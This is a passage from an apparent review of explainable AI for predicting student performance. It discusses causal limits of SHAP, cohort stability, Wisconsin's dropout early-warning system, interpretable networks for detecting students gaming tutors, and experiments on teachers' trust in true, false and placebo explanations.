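An auditor can test for differences directly by comparing how many students the model flags in each group, how many of them pass anyway, and how many failing students it misses. The auditor can also look for proxies by training a second model to predict the demographic feature from the other inputs. In the example of the two schools, the second model would be right 90% of the time from the school alone. Once the comparison has found a gap between groups, attributions can help locate the features that produce it.

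### From association to cause

Ana's teacher might respond to a correct explanation by reminding her about the quizzes. But suppose Ana misses the quizzes because she works in the evenings, and the job also leaves her too tired to study. The reminders might change the feature without changing her result.

A simplified course with 200 students shows the difference. Half the students have evening jobs, and the quizzes themselves have no effect on exam results.

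| | Students | Miss quizzes | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening job | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| No evening job | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Within each row, students who miss quizzes fail at the same rate as those who do them. But the course doesn't record students' jobs, so the model's only input is whether they miss quizzes. Of the 100 students who miss them, 80 have jobs, and 52 of the 100 fail. Of the 100 who do them, 20 have jobs, and 28 of the 100 fail. The model therefore learns a failure risk of 0.52 for students who miss quizzes and 0.28 for those who do them, and SHAP correctly attributes the difference to the quizzes.

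Now suppose the reminders persuade everyone to do the quizzes. The model predicts that 56 of the 200 students will fail, but 80 still do, as before. The model also gives every student the same risk, 0.28, so its warnings no longer single out the students with jobs.

Causal inference has separate notation for the two quantities. *P*(fail | quizzes done) is the failure rate among students who do the quizzes of their own accord, here 0.28. *P*(fail | do(quizzes done)) is the rate if the course gets everyone to do them. If the job is the only cause that quizzes and results share, the second rate is

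$$P(\text{fail}\mid do(Q)) = \sum_{J} P(\text{fail}\mid Q, J)\,P(J) = 0.60 \times 0.5 + 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

where *Q* stands for doing the quizzes and *J* for whether a student has an evening job. An explanation method can't recover the 0.40 from the model, which has no information about jobs. A counterfactual that tells Ana to do her quizzes has the same weakness, even though she could follow it.

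Adding the job to the model would solve the problem in this example, but extra features can hide a cause. Suppose Ana's job matters only because it reduces her study time. If the model also receives her study time, it can predict her result just as well without the job. The job may then get an attribution of zero, even though working fewer shifts would help her.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause is easiest to notice when it leads to absurd advice. In the programming course that Hoq and colleagues studied, spending a long time on assignments lowered the predicted exam grade. The likely reason is that struggling students take longer. No teacher would tell them to spend less time. Advice to do more quizzes also treats a predictor as a cause, but it sounds sensible, so a teacher has less reason to question it.

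Researchers still make this inference. Paul and colleagues point out that marks in two subjects, or school results from classes X and XII, predict academic performance well, and conclude that explanations can be used to direct interventions at certain groups of students. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to help, but it doesn't establish what help would work, and a university can't change anyone's school results. In *Explaining Student Performance Prediction and Generating Personalized Actionable Feedback*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and use SHAP to produce feedback for individual students from a boosted-tree model of Open University data. Advising a student to raise a feature because it has a large negative SHAP value assumes that the feature affects the result.

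A warning can be useful without a causal explanation. A tutor who phones Ana may learn in a few minutes about her job, which no analysis of the model could reveal. An explanation of the model's prediction might even make the call less useful if it leads the tutor to talk only about quizzes.

Some researchers have tried to add the missing causal knowledge. In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz (2022) argues that predictions alone can't guide interventions and proposes using them as a first, exploratory step in a longer process. *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction* combines explainable AI with social science methods. In Ana's course, a researcher following this approach could use SHAP to see that the model relies on missed quizzes, interview students about why they miss them, and then collect data on their jobs.

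*Thinking Causally in EDM*, a 2024 tutorial that Cohausz helped present, teaches education researchers to build directed acyclic graphs. These diagrams have an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and contain no loops. The graph for the simplified course has one arrow from the job to the quizzes and another from the job to failing. A researcher can see from this graph that a fair comparison must be between students with the same job status, as in the formula above.

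The graph is itself an assumption. The course could produce the same failure rates of 52% and 28% if jobs had no effect and the quizzes helped students learn, so a researcher can't tell which is true from data on quizzes and results alone. The researcher could also record jobs and any other common causes, but would have to think of all of them. Alternatively, the researcher could send reminders to a random half of the students. Both halves would then have about the same share of students with jobs, so a difference in their results would measure the effect of the reminders even if nobody had thought of jobs.

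### From one cohort to the next

The advice teachers get from these models is usually based on data from past students, whose results are already known. Tiukhova and colleagues tested whether SHAP rankings remain stable across cohorts. They used records from 2018 to 2021 for two first-year courses at a Belgian university, Accountancy and Global Economics, each with about 700 students a year. They computed 16 features of online study behaviour, such as total session time and how regularly students worked, and trained eight types of model to predict who would pass.

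The study habits changed a great deal. In Accountancy, the distributions of 10 of the 16 features differed significantly between the first two years, and 14 differed significantly between the second and third years, when the course moved into the COVID-19 pandemic. The rankings changed too, as these Kendall correlations show for the eight features that ranked highest in Accountancy in the earlier year.

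| Model | 2018–19 to 2019–20: same model, new students | 2018–19 to 2019–20: retrained model | 2019–20 to 2020–21: same model, new students | 2019–20 to 2020–21: retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

For the "same model" columns, the researchers explained one trained model's predictions for two successive years of students. The rankings agree well, but this is weak evidence that last year's advice still applies. The model keeps the patterns it learned in the earlier year, and SHAP describes those patterns without using the new students' exam results, so it could still rank session time first even if session time no longer predicted success.

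The "retrained" columns compare the old model with one trained on the new year's data, using the same students for both. Agreement is lower here, and in the pandemic year the random forest's two rankings were almost unrelated. The share of top-eight features that two rankings have in common is 0.65 for the random forest and 0.59 for the support vector machine, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance when each list contains eight of the 16 features.

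Some of this change may come from retraining itself, especially since each training set has only about 630 students. None of the study's comparisons measures this effect, so they can't separate it from a change in how students learn. But the random forest's sharp fall in the pandemic year suggests that the cohort mattered.

An explanation can stop applying even when the model remains accurate. In Global Economics, most of the old models predicted the next year's results without a significant loss of accuracy, and retraining did not significantly improve accuracy. Yet the support vector machine's rankings before and after retraining had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40. A university that monitored only accuracy would have seen no reason to revise its advice.

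One feature, total session time, did stay among the top eight for all eight types of model, in both courses and both pairs of years. Tiukhova and colleagues interpret their naive Bayes plots as showing that more activity "positively influences academic success", and suggest that teachers use such plots when advising students. The feature's stability doesn't justify this causal wording, because if motivated students both study longer and pass more often every year, session time will keep its rank whether or not longer sessions help. Pokos Lukinec, Oreški and Vlahek (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Temporal Stability of Student Success Predictors*, still treat the long-term reliability of such features as an open question.

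### An early-warning system in use

The gap between the students used to train a model and the students it makes predictions about is longer when the outcome takes years to arrive. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. For its 2020–21 predictions, it was trained on data from students who had been in the same grade five to nine years earlier, because later students had not yet reached graduation. The system combined models such as random forests and boosted trees, and used more than 40 features, including test scores, race, family income and school size.

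Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated nearly a decade of its use. Their main analysis covers about 215,000 students who received a score in eighth grade and whose graduation outcomes were known.

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
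| Low | 83% | nearly 97% |

The labels sort students well, though most students with a high-risk label still graduate on time. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system. The scores were generally too low, but students with higher scores graduated more often.

Which groups the system served better depends on the measure. The scores were closer to the real graduation rates for non-White students, students with disabilities and students from low-income families than for their peers. But schools use the scores to decide whom to help first. Among students with a real graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.60, so a school that starts with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern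 across the whole range of scores and recommend correcting the scores by group. The correction could increase the model's reliance on race, and with it the SHAP value for race, while making the order of priority fairer.

To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below a cut-off. These students had almost the same scores but different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be an effect of the label. For 1,888 students near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate for the moderate-risk label was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

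An effect as large as the first estimate would be valuable, since it roughly equals the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. The method does not measure the effect on students far below the cut-off, who may respond differently. It measures the effect of a label rather than an explanation, and that effect depends on what each school did after seeing the label.

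Randomised trials of other early-warning systems give limited support. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grade averages did not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failures fell too. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

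Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the system needed individual data. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district. Each model ranked 11% of students as most at risk, and 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the school-based model's group. They argue that both groups have plenty of room for improvement, so a programme that raises everyone's chances by five percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either. This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. In the test set of about 40,000 students, the school-based model would reach roughly 300 fewer of the students who did not graduate on time. It also gives low priority to struggling students in successful districts.

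An explanation's reference group also affects how a school might respond to it. If a counsellor compares a student with schoolmates, the explanation lists only personal features, such as absences and test scores. If the counsellor compares the same student with students across the state, the school may account for much of the risk. Both explanations can be faithful, but the first suggests tutoring and the second suggests more resources for the school. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school- or district-level predictions offer a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution that this finding depends on the state's segregation and may not apply elsewhere.

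Wisconsin DPI, the state's education department, told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system and would withdraw the data on October 12, 2023, while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. The on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Students who graduated on time that year had started high school in 2021, when the system was still running, so the increase doesn't show that schools do better without the warnings.

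## Neural networks built to be readable

The Wisconsin system's models were opaque, so a counsellor would have needed a post-hoc explanation to learn why a student was labelled high-risk. The main alternative is to train a model to be interpretable by design. As *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling* recounts, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc methods are too problematic for high-stakes decisions, and Swamy and others later urged education researchers to follow her advice.

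### The argument and the replies to it

The argument for building readable networks starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation leaves out part of what the model computes. An explanation that reproduced every output in a readable form could replace the model. A counterfactual explanation gives the model's output exactly, but only for one changed record.

The second premise is that the errors are hard to detect, both for readers such as Ana's teacher and with the usual tests of faithfulness. The third is that the errors harm students, for example when a tutor spends the available hour on the wrong problem, or when a student who contests a warning argues against a reason the model never used. The conclusion is that the model itself should be readable where decisions affect students.

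That conclusion also assumes that a readable model can predict about as well. Defenders of post-hoc methods often dispute this. Yu and colleagues state that models with readable structures often predict less accurately. If such a model misses more of the students who will fail, choosing it for its transparency harms those students.

Defenders can also reply that a model built to be readable may be too large to understand. A logistic regression on a ten-week online course has 420 weights, and the decision tree that copied a simple count of ten warning signs had 462 endpoints. A person can still check any single prediction exactly, but cannot keep the whole model in mind. Obscure inputs cause a similar problem. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) sets out principles for automated scoring of student work. They require that every input represent something a person can identify in the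 work, and that a person be able to carry out each step of the scoring and replace its result.

A third reply is that opaque models are already in use. A university that bought its warning system usually can't retrain it, and the students it flags this term need an explanation now. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the argument, which is about what developers should build next.

Readability also ensures only that an explanation is faithful to the model. The model that predicted failure from missed quizzes alone, without data on evening jobs, was perfectly readable, but reminders based on it would not have helped any students.

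### Earlier detectors of gaming

One of the most fully documented attempts to build a readable neural network for education aimed to detect students gaming the system. It used records of 59 students who spent a school year working with Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a mathematics program that offers hints. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of actions, called clips, and found gaming in 708 (6.8%).

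Researchers had already built three detectors from these clips. Baker and de Carvalho trained a machine-learning model in 2008. In 2014, Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker asked an expert to think aloud while judging clips, turned the expert's reasoning into yes/no features, and wrote 13 patterns that indicate gaming. In one pattern, a student clicks through the hints to the last one, enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong one. In 2019, Paquette and Baker trained a set of naive Bayes classifiers on features derived from the same expert analysis. They judged the 13 patterns the most interpretable of the three detectors. An earlier comparison also found that the patterns transferred better to other tutoring programs than the 2008 model did.

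### A network that consists only of patterns

Pinto and Paquette wanted a neural network to learn such patterns from the data. They represented each clip as a grid of 0s and 1s, with a column for each action and a row for each feature. They used only clips of exactly five actions, about 85% of the total.

The network has a single convolutional layer with 2,048 filters. Each filter is a smaller grid, three actions wide, that the program slides along the clip. At each position, the program multiplies the overlapping entries and adds the products. If the filter contains only 0s and 1s, the sum is the number of 1s in the filter that match the student's actions. A 1 then means the feature must be present, and a 0 means it doesn't matter.

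Ordinary training would produce weights such as 0.37 or −1.2, which can't be read this way. Pinto and Paquette therefore add four penalties to the usual measure of prediction error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i P_i, \qquad P_1 = \sum_{w} |w^2 - w|$$

Each γ sets how strongly its penalty counts. The first penalty, *P*₁, sums a term over every filter weight *w*. The term is 0 when *w* is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when *w* is 0.5, so training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The second penalty discourages filters that require many features in one action. The third discourages filters that require one action to be, say, both a hint request and a wrong answer. The fourth discourages other impossible combinations, such as a feature of hint requests with a feature of answers.

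Readable filters alone don't make a network readable. Usually, a further layer multiplies each filter's result by a learned weight, so a reader has to interpret those weights too. An earlier version of the network, which Pinto (2024) described in a presentation, had such a layer. The 2025 network replaces it with a layer that learns nothing. This layer takes each filter's best match in the clip and divides it by the filter's number of 1s. The result, *p*, is the share of the pattern's conditions that the student met. The layer then computes

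$$a = \sigma\bigl(t\,(p - \beta)\bigr)$$

where β is just below 1, for example 0.99, and *t* is large. Suppose a pattern has five conditions and *t* is 100. A student who meets four of them has a *p* of 0.8, which gives a value of almost exactly zero. A student who meets all five gets 0.73. The network's output is close to the largest such value, so it passes 0.5 only if at least one pattern matches completely. The whole model is therefore one long rule, which flags a clip if it matches the first pattern, or the second, or any other.

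Training this network was difficult because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow. Pinto and Paquette started with an ordinary output layer, shifted gradually to the exact-match layer, and introduced the penalties one after another. Learning still stalled, so they restarted the process at regular intervals, for 50 rounds in all. Each time, they replaced the filters that were empty or whose matches were examples of gaming less than 30% of the time.

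The 50 rounds produced 102,400 filters. Of these, 25,981 passed the 30% threshold, but only 1,359 were distinct. Removing patterns that were special cases of more general ones left 210. Pinto and Paquette ranked these by how often their matches in the training data were gaming, and kept the top 132 after checking performance on separate validation clips. This selection took place outside the network that produced the patterns.

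### How well the patterns detect gaming

On 2,170 unseen clips, the network was right 90.9% of the time. That is worse than never flagging anyone, because about 94% of the clips contain no gaming. The reported precision and recall imply that it found about 57 of roughly 135 gaming clips and raised about 119 false alarms. With a chance agreement of about 0.867, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.909 - 0.867}{1 - 0.867} \approx 0.32$$

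| Detector | Kappa on unseen clips |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model, 2008 | 0.218 |
| 13 expert patterns, 2014 | 0.330 |
| Naive Bayes on expert-informed features, 2019 | 0.376 |
| 132 learned patterns, 2025 | 0.319 |

The gap in kappa between the expert patterns and the learned ones is too small to matter, because with so few gaming clips the standard error is about 0.05. The learned patterns raised proportionally fewer false alarms, but they found 42% of the gaming clips, compared with 53% for the expert patterns.

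The table doesn't show how much the constraints reduce accuracy, because it has no results for the same network without them. Pinto and Paquette left that experiment to future work. The 2019 classifiers scored higher than the readable network, but they also used different features.

The learned patterns fitted the training clips much better than the expert patterns did, with a kappa of 0.541 compared with 0.430. On the test data, the expert patterns' kappa fell to 0.330, a smaller drop than that of the learned patterns. Pinto and Paquette conclude from the test result that their network did not overfit, but its larger drop suggests that some learned patterns reflect chance features of the training data. In training, the network correctly flagged about 210 gaming clips, fewer than two per pattern if each clip is counted once.

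### What a learned pattern is

The network reproduced none of the 13 expert patterns. A learned pattern has 12 conditions on average and an expert pattern about five. Turning a learned pattern into an expert one takes 13.5 changes on average, so a typical pair shares fewer than two conditions. Only three pairs came close to matching.

Two very different sets of patterns therefore detect gaming about equally well. Each learned pattern accurately describes the network, but it would be wrong to present the set as the way students game the system. Even the learned set depends on expert knowledge, since its features came from the 2014 analysis, and Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that few other tasks have such carefully designed features. The patterns also describe only students' actions. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* points out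 that researchers have not yet fully explored what students think while gaming, and that interventions may fail without this knowledge.

The learned patterns could still include signs of gaming that the expert had left out. In *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, Pinto (2025) explored this possibility by interviewing an expert, who judged most of the patterns to be valid signs of gaming. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion. A pattern with a dozen conditions may also look like gaming because of two or three of them, while the rest are accidental.

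Whether the model is intelligible depends on the question. All 132 patterns together contain nearly 1,600 conditions, too many to remember. But a teacher who asks about one warning needs only the pattern that matched, with about four conditions for each of three actions. Pinto and Paquette show how to present that pattern as a grid, a list or a few sentences. It is harder to explain why a clip was not flagged, because the full answer is that the clip failed at least one condition in every pattern. If a clip matches several patterns, the student could avoid the warning only by no longer matching any of them.

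Pinto and Paquette had not yet tested their explanations on people, but the dissertation reports a test in which education researchers used the explanations to predict the model's output and to work out how to change it. Pinto found that they could do both accurately, whether or not they had expertise in machine learning. This is good evidence that people can apply the patterns, but not that anyone can grasp the whole set. Teachers may also find records of student actions harder to read than education researchers do.

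### Networks that show which inputs they use

Other designs make only part of the network readable. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, presents two that were tested on online courses.

The first, MultiModN, has a separate module for each type of data. Each module updates a shared list of numbers, and the network can make a prediction after every update. A teacher could see a student's predicted chance of passing after the network processes the quiz data, and again after it adds the video data. On a ten-week course with 5,611 students, its balanced accuracy was 93% for passing and 83% for dropout. A comparable network that processed all the data at once scored 92% and 87%. The successive predictions are accurate records of what the network computed, but the credit each type of data receives depends on the order of the modules,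 as it does in the Break Down method. The computation inside each module also remains opaque.

The second design, InterpretCC, selects a few inputs for each student. In its "feature gating" version, one network takes all the features and selects some of them, and a second network makes the prediction from those alone. This version used about 10% of the 45 features per student. In the "group routing" version, people or a language model first sort the features into groups such as regularity and effort. A gating network then selects groups, and the model combines the outputs of separate networks, one per selected group, in a weighted sum.

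The table shows balanced accuracy for predictions from the first 40% of four courses. The neural additive model, another readable design, trains a small network for each feature and adds their outputs.

| Course | Opaque network | Neural additive model | Feature gating | Group routing, best grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Signal Processing | 82.8% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Geomatics | 73.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
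| Household Water Treatment | 73.9% | 73.1% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| African Cities | 74.9% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 72.1% |

Feature gating scored higher than the opaque network in three of the four courses, and Swamy and colleagues found the difference significant in two. Ignoring most features may help by removing noise. But the scores average only three training runs, and the last column shows only the best of three groupings for each course, which makes the results look better. In Geomatics, the worst grouping scored 69.6%, 12 points below the best. The choice of groups is meant to make the model easier to understand, but it can also determine whether the model predicts well.

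Swamy's thesis describes the explanations as guaranteed to be faithful, since the second network receives only the selected features. But the first network, which selects them, receives every feature and is opaque. Suppose it passes on late submissions only for students with low video time, and the second network gives a risk of 0.70 for missed quizzes with late submissions and 0.30 for missed quizzes alone. Ana's explanation would list her missed quizzes and late work. If she watched the videos, the first network would no longer pass on the late work, and her risk would fall to 0.30. Her video time would therefore decide whether she gets a warning, but the explanation would not include it. Swamy acknowledges that the selecting network is a black box and defends this as a way to keep explanations short, though a readable selecting network would be possible.

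In a user study, 56 teachers rated how four interpretable designs explained their predictions for four students. On a five-point scale that combined usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness, feature gating scored 3.78, group routing 3.41, an older concept-based network 3.38 and the neural additive model 3.20. The older network scored highest for completeness. The study did not include LIME or SHAP, so it doesn't show that teachers prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations. The ratings also depend on how the explanations were presented, and the researchers had to heavily rework the output of the older network and the neural additive model to make it understandable.

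### How much accuracy a readable model loses

For tables of student features, readable models often lose little accuracy. Gunasekara and Saarela's decision tree was right for about 31 fewer students in every 1,000 than their neural network. In *Explainable AI and Machine Learning for Exam-based Student Evaluation* (2025), the best model for predicting grade averages was ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The study still explained it with SHAP and LIME, although its weights can be read directly.

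Giving up an opaque model sometimes loses hardly any accuracy. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (2026) compared six models with a baseline that predicted the median score for everyone. A neural network had an average error of 3.03 points per student, compared with 3.14 for the baseline. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.25 points better than the baseline to 0.03 points worse. The two linear models, ridge regression and elastic net, had larger errors than the neural network, but the network's small improvement over the median is little reason to accept a model that people can't read.

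Explainable boosting machines are a promising middle option that learns a curve for each feature, can add a table for selected pairs of features, and sums the results. A table for missed quizzes and late submissions would directly show the extra risk in Ana's case. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that these models are in general about as accurate as boosted trees and random forests. But *Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression for Predicting Student Learning Satisfaction* (2025) notes that education researchers have made little effort to apply such methods. With 420 features, a developer would have to choose among 87,990 possible pairs to keep the model readable.

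In knowledge tracing, the effect of readability on accuracy is harder to judge because many of the proposed models are only partly readable. Cognitive diagnosis models estimate a student's skills at one point in time. Yu and colleagues cite one that became easier to interpret, without losing accuracy, after its developers replaced its standard layers with learned curves. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) adds explicit teaching rules to a recurrent network and reports better predictions as well as explanations that a person can trace. For example, the rules made it possible to see that signs of non-mastery affected the predictions more than signs of mastery. But the network still combines the rules with a hidden state, so a person can trace the arithmetic without knowing what every number means.

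## Which explanations teachers believe

Teachers rarely see the results of a faithfulness test, so they judge an explanation by how plausible it is. A false reason, such as Ana's video habits, can convince them if it sounds plausible.

An experiment can therefore show that explanations raise teachers' trust without showing that teachers can tell a good explanation from a bad one. To test this, researchers have to include at least one explanation they know to be false and see whether teachers reject it.

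### A false explanation among three

In their 2023 study comparing LIME and SHAP on nine courses, Swamy and colleagues also interviewed 26 university educators for 30 to 45 minutes each. The first five interviews were pilots, which left 21 for the analysis. Ten of the 21 educators considered two versions of a functional programming course, one a MOOC and the other a flipped classroom, where students watch the lectures before class. The other 11 considered two MOOCs taught in French, one on numerical analysis for engineers and one on geomatics (measuring and mapping land).

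Before seeing any explanation, the educators picked the two features they thought most indicative of success in each course and the two most indicative of failure. They chose from 11 features for the programming courses and eight for the other two courses. They then saw three bar charts of the average importance scores for each course, labelled M1, M2 and M3, and said which chart they agreed with most.

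Two of the charts came from LIME and SHAP. The third came from the contrastive explanation method, but the researchers had falsified it by switching the signs, so that indicators of passing appeared as indicators of failing. They told the educators that all three methods were state of the art and that the networks had a balanced accuracy of at least 90%.

| Course | LIME | SHAP | False explanation |
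|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, flipped classroom | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Functional programming, MOOC | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Numerical analysis, MOOC | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Geomatics, MOOC | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% |

(For the last cell the paper prints 19.2%, but two of 11 people is 18.2%.)

In the programming MOOC, more educators chose the false explanation than either of the others. Across all four courses, educators chose the false explanation 12 times out of 42, LIME 13 times and SHAP 17 times. Random picking would have given each about 14, so the educators as a group hardly avoided the false explanation.

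The 12 choices out of 42 may not reflect real belief. The question was which explanation the educators agreed with most, so someone who doubted all three could still name one. The educators also noticed that the charts conflicted. Their average rating of how well the methods agreed was between 2.09 and 2.8 for every course, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The charts were also hard to read. Interviewees struggled to grasp that a long green bar for video time meant that video time mattered for identifying students who pass, not that more video was better. A reader who misunderstands the colours is unlikely to notice that someone has swapped them. Those who voted for LIME or SHAP were also not necessarily choosing a faithful explanation, since the two methods disagreed about several features and nobody had tested either against the networks.

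### Did the educators choose what they already believed?

Only three of the 21 educators preferred the same method for both of their courses. They could not knowingly stick with one method, because the researchers shuffled the labels between courses. LIME might be M1 on the first set of charts and M3 on the second, so the educators had to judge each chart by its content. Of the 11 who saw both numerical analysis and geomatics, none chose LIME for numerical analysis, but nine chose it for geomatics.

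Swamy and colleagues suggest that people trusted the explanation that best fitted their prior beliefs. This is plausible, and the initial ranking could have strengthened the effect by making people commit to an opinion, but the evidence is thin. The features that educators had ranked as signs of passing or failing matched their chosen explanation in only 26.49% of cases. The study doesn't report the figure for the explanations they rejected. If that figure was 10%, prior beliefs probably influenced the choice, whereas a figure near 26% would suggest that they didn't.

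The researchers may also have misdescribed the second pair of courses to interview participants. They chose these courses to contrast high and low "active learning", measured by the number of quizzes per video. The course table lists 9.14 quizzes per video for numerical analysis and 3.89 for geomatics. But according to the description of the interviews, the researchers told participants that numerical analysis had many videos and few quizzes, and that geomatics had the reverse. The results section is inconsistent about which course it labels high and which low. If the interview description is right, 11 educators were misinformed about the courses when they judged explanations of quiz and video habits, and some may have rejected an accurate chart because it didn't fit the course as described to them.

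The sample is so small that one person changes a percentage by nine or ten points, and it came largely from the researchers' own networks. All the participants taught science, engineering or computing, 16 of the 21 were professors or lecturers, and 12 had taught a MOOC. People with this background can probably read a chart of feature scores more easily than most schoolteachers, so schoolteachers may have even more difficulty spotting the false one. However, the charts described whole courses. A teacher who knows a student might notice a false explanation of that student's prediction more often, or might believe it more readily if it fits what they already think of the student.

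At the end of the interview, the researchers listed the features whose importance differed most between the two courses and asked the educators how they would use this information. Eighteen of the 21 (about 86%) proposed at least one change to a course. In the programming group, 70% suggested modifying the curriculum, for instance by reordering the material. In the other group, 45.5% suggested spreading problems differently over the course and 36.4% suggested shorter videos.

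Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations are useful for course design. They may be, but an experienced lecturer could probably propose shorter videos after reading almost any list of features. A comparison group given randomly chosen features would show how many of the ideas came from the explanations. Without that comparison, the safer conclusion is that educators are willing to act on explanations even when they disagree about which to trust.

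### Explanations in the terms of the subject

Charts of clicks and session times don't describe students the way teachers usually do. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for an AI system's recommendations by having 41 practising chemistry teachers judge all of them. The teachers found explanations based on the subject easier to understand than those based on data. Understanding, trust and acceptance of the recommendations were positively correlated. The teachers' views on teaching and the system's potential to reduce their workload also influenced whether they would adopt it.

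The correlation could mean that understanding an explanation leads to trust, or that teachers who already trust a system make more effort to understand it. Translating an explanation into subject terms can also make it less faithful to the model. Suppose a model groups chemistry students by which quiz questions they got wrong. "These students confuse ionic and covalent bonds" is much more useful to a teacher than a list of question numbers. But the model contains nothing about bonds, so this is someone's interpretation, and it could be wrong even if the list of questions is exactly what the model used.

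A randomised experiment gives better evidence that explanations themselves raise trust. Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, recruited 59 trainee teachers to work with neural networks that analyse what people say in lessons. All of them first saw the models' analysis alone, and then 30 also received explanations while the other 29 did not. The group with explanations reported significantly higher trust in the models and more willingness to use them. In a companion study by Wang and Chen (2024), seven science and technology teachers were satisfied with explanations of this type.

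The two groups of trainees did not differ significantly in cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. This is encouraging, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured effort only during an experiment, not workload over a school year.

The abstracts of the chemistry and classroom-dialogue studies mention no false explanations. Their results therefore show that teachers like and trust certain explanations, but not that this trust depends on whether the explanations are true. If a model misclassifies a third of classroom remarks, an explanation that raises trust in all its output equally would make a teacher more likely to accept the errors.

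### Placebo explanations

The control group of trainee teachers saw no explanation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of simply receiving an explanation. Giving the control group a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information about why the model produced its output, could help separate the two.

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert used this control with 37 students aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a platform with over 1,000 multiple-choice mathematics exercises. Its algorithm searched for exercises slightly above a student's level and recommended the three that similar students had solved in the fewest attempts. Each student solved five exercises and saw new recommendations after every one. Twelve students saw a real explanation, with a statement that the exercise matched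 their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read only that Wiski recommended the exercise because of its algorithm's calculations. The remaining 13 saw no explanation.

The main measure of trust averaged students' answers to questions about the platform's competence, goodwill, honesty and transparency, and about their intention to return. On this measure, students given real explanations trusted the platform more than those given the placebo (p = 0.013) or no explanation (p = 0.014). The placebo and no-explanation groups did not differ significantly. Students therefore seem to have responded to the explanations' content, and several in the placebo group complained that their sentence explained nothing. However, real explanations made no significant difference to students' answers to a single direct question about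 whether they trusted the recommendations.

Students who received no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who received a real one (p = 0.007) or a placebo (p = 0.039). The placebo, an empty sentence, may therefore have made students more likely to follow the algorithm even though it didn't make them report more trust. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had only about a dozen students and the study made many comparisons. Choosing a mathematics exercise also carries little risk. Still, the result is a reason to record what people do as well as what they say about trust. Self-reports were also unreliable because two students who had received no explanation praised the site for explaining its choices.

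Ooge and colleagues cite two experiments from other settings with differing results. In one, placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. In the other, they made an image recognition system seem less accurate.

A placebo tests something different from the false explanation in the interviews about online courses. If a real explanation does better than a placebo, its content matters to people, but a false explanation that was equally specific and sensible might have done just as well. For Ana's warning, the placebo would be "the system calculated a high risk", and the false explanation would be "she hardly watches the videos". A teacher could dismiss the first and still believe the second. An experiment would need both controls to show that teachers respond to whether an explanation is true.

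### Explanations rewritten by a language model

Since 2024, several research groups have used large language models to turn attributions into prose. Readers can rely on this prose only if the attribution describes the predictive model correctly and the text describes the attribution correctly. Fluent writing can make errors in either step harder to notice.

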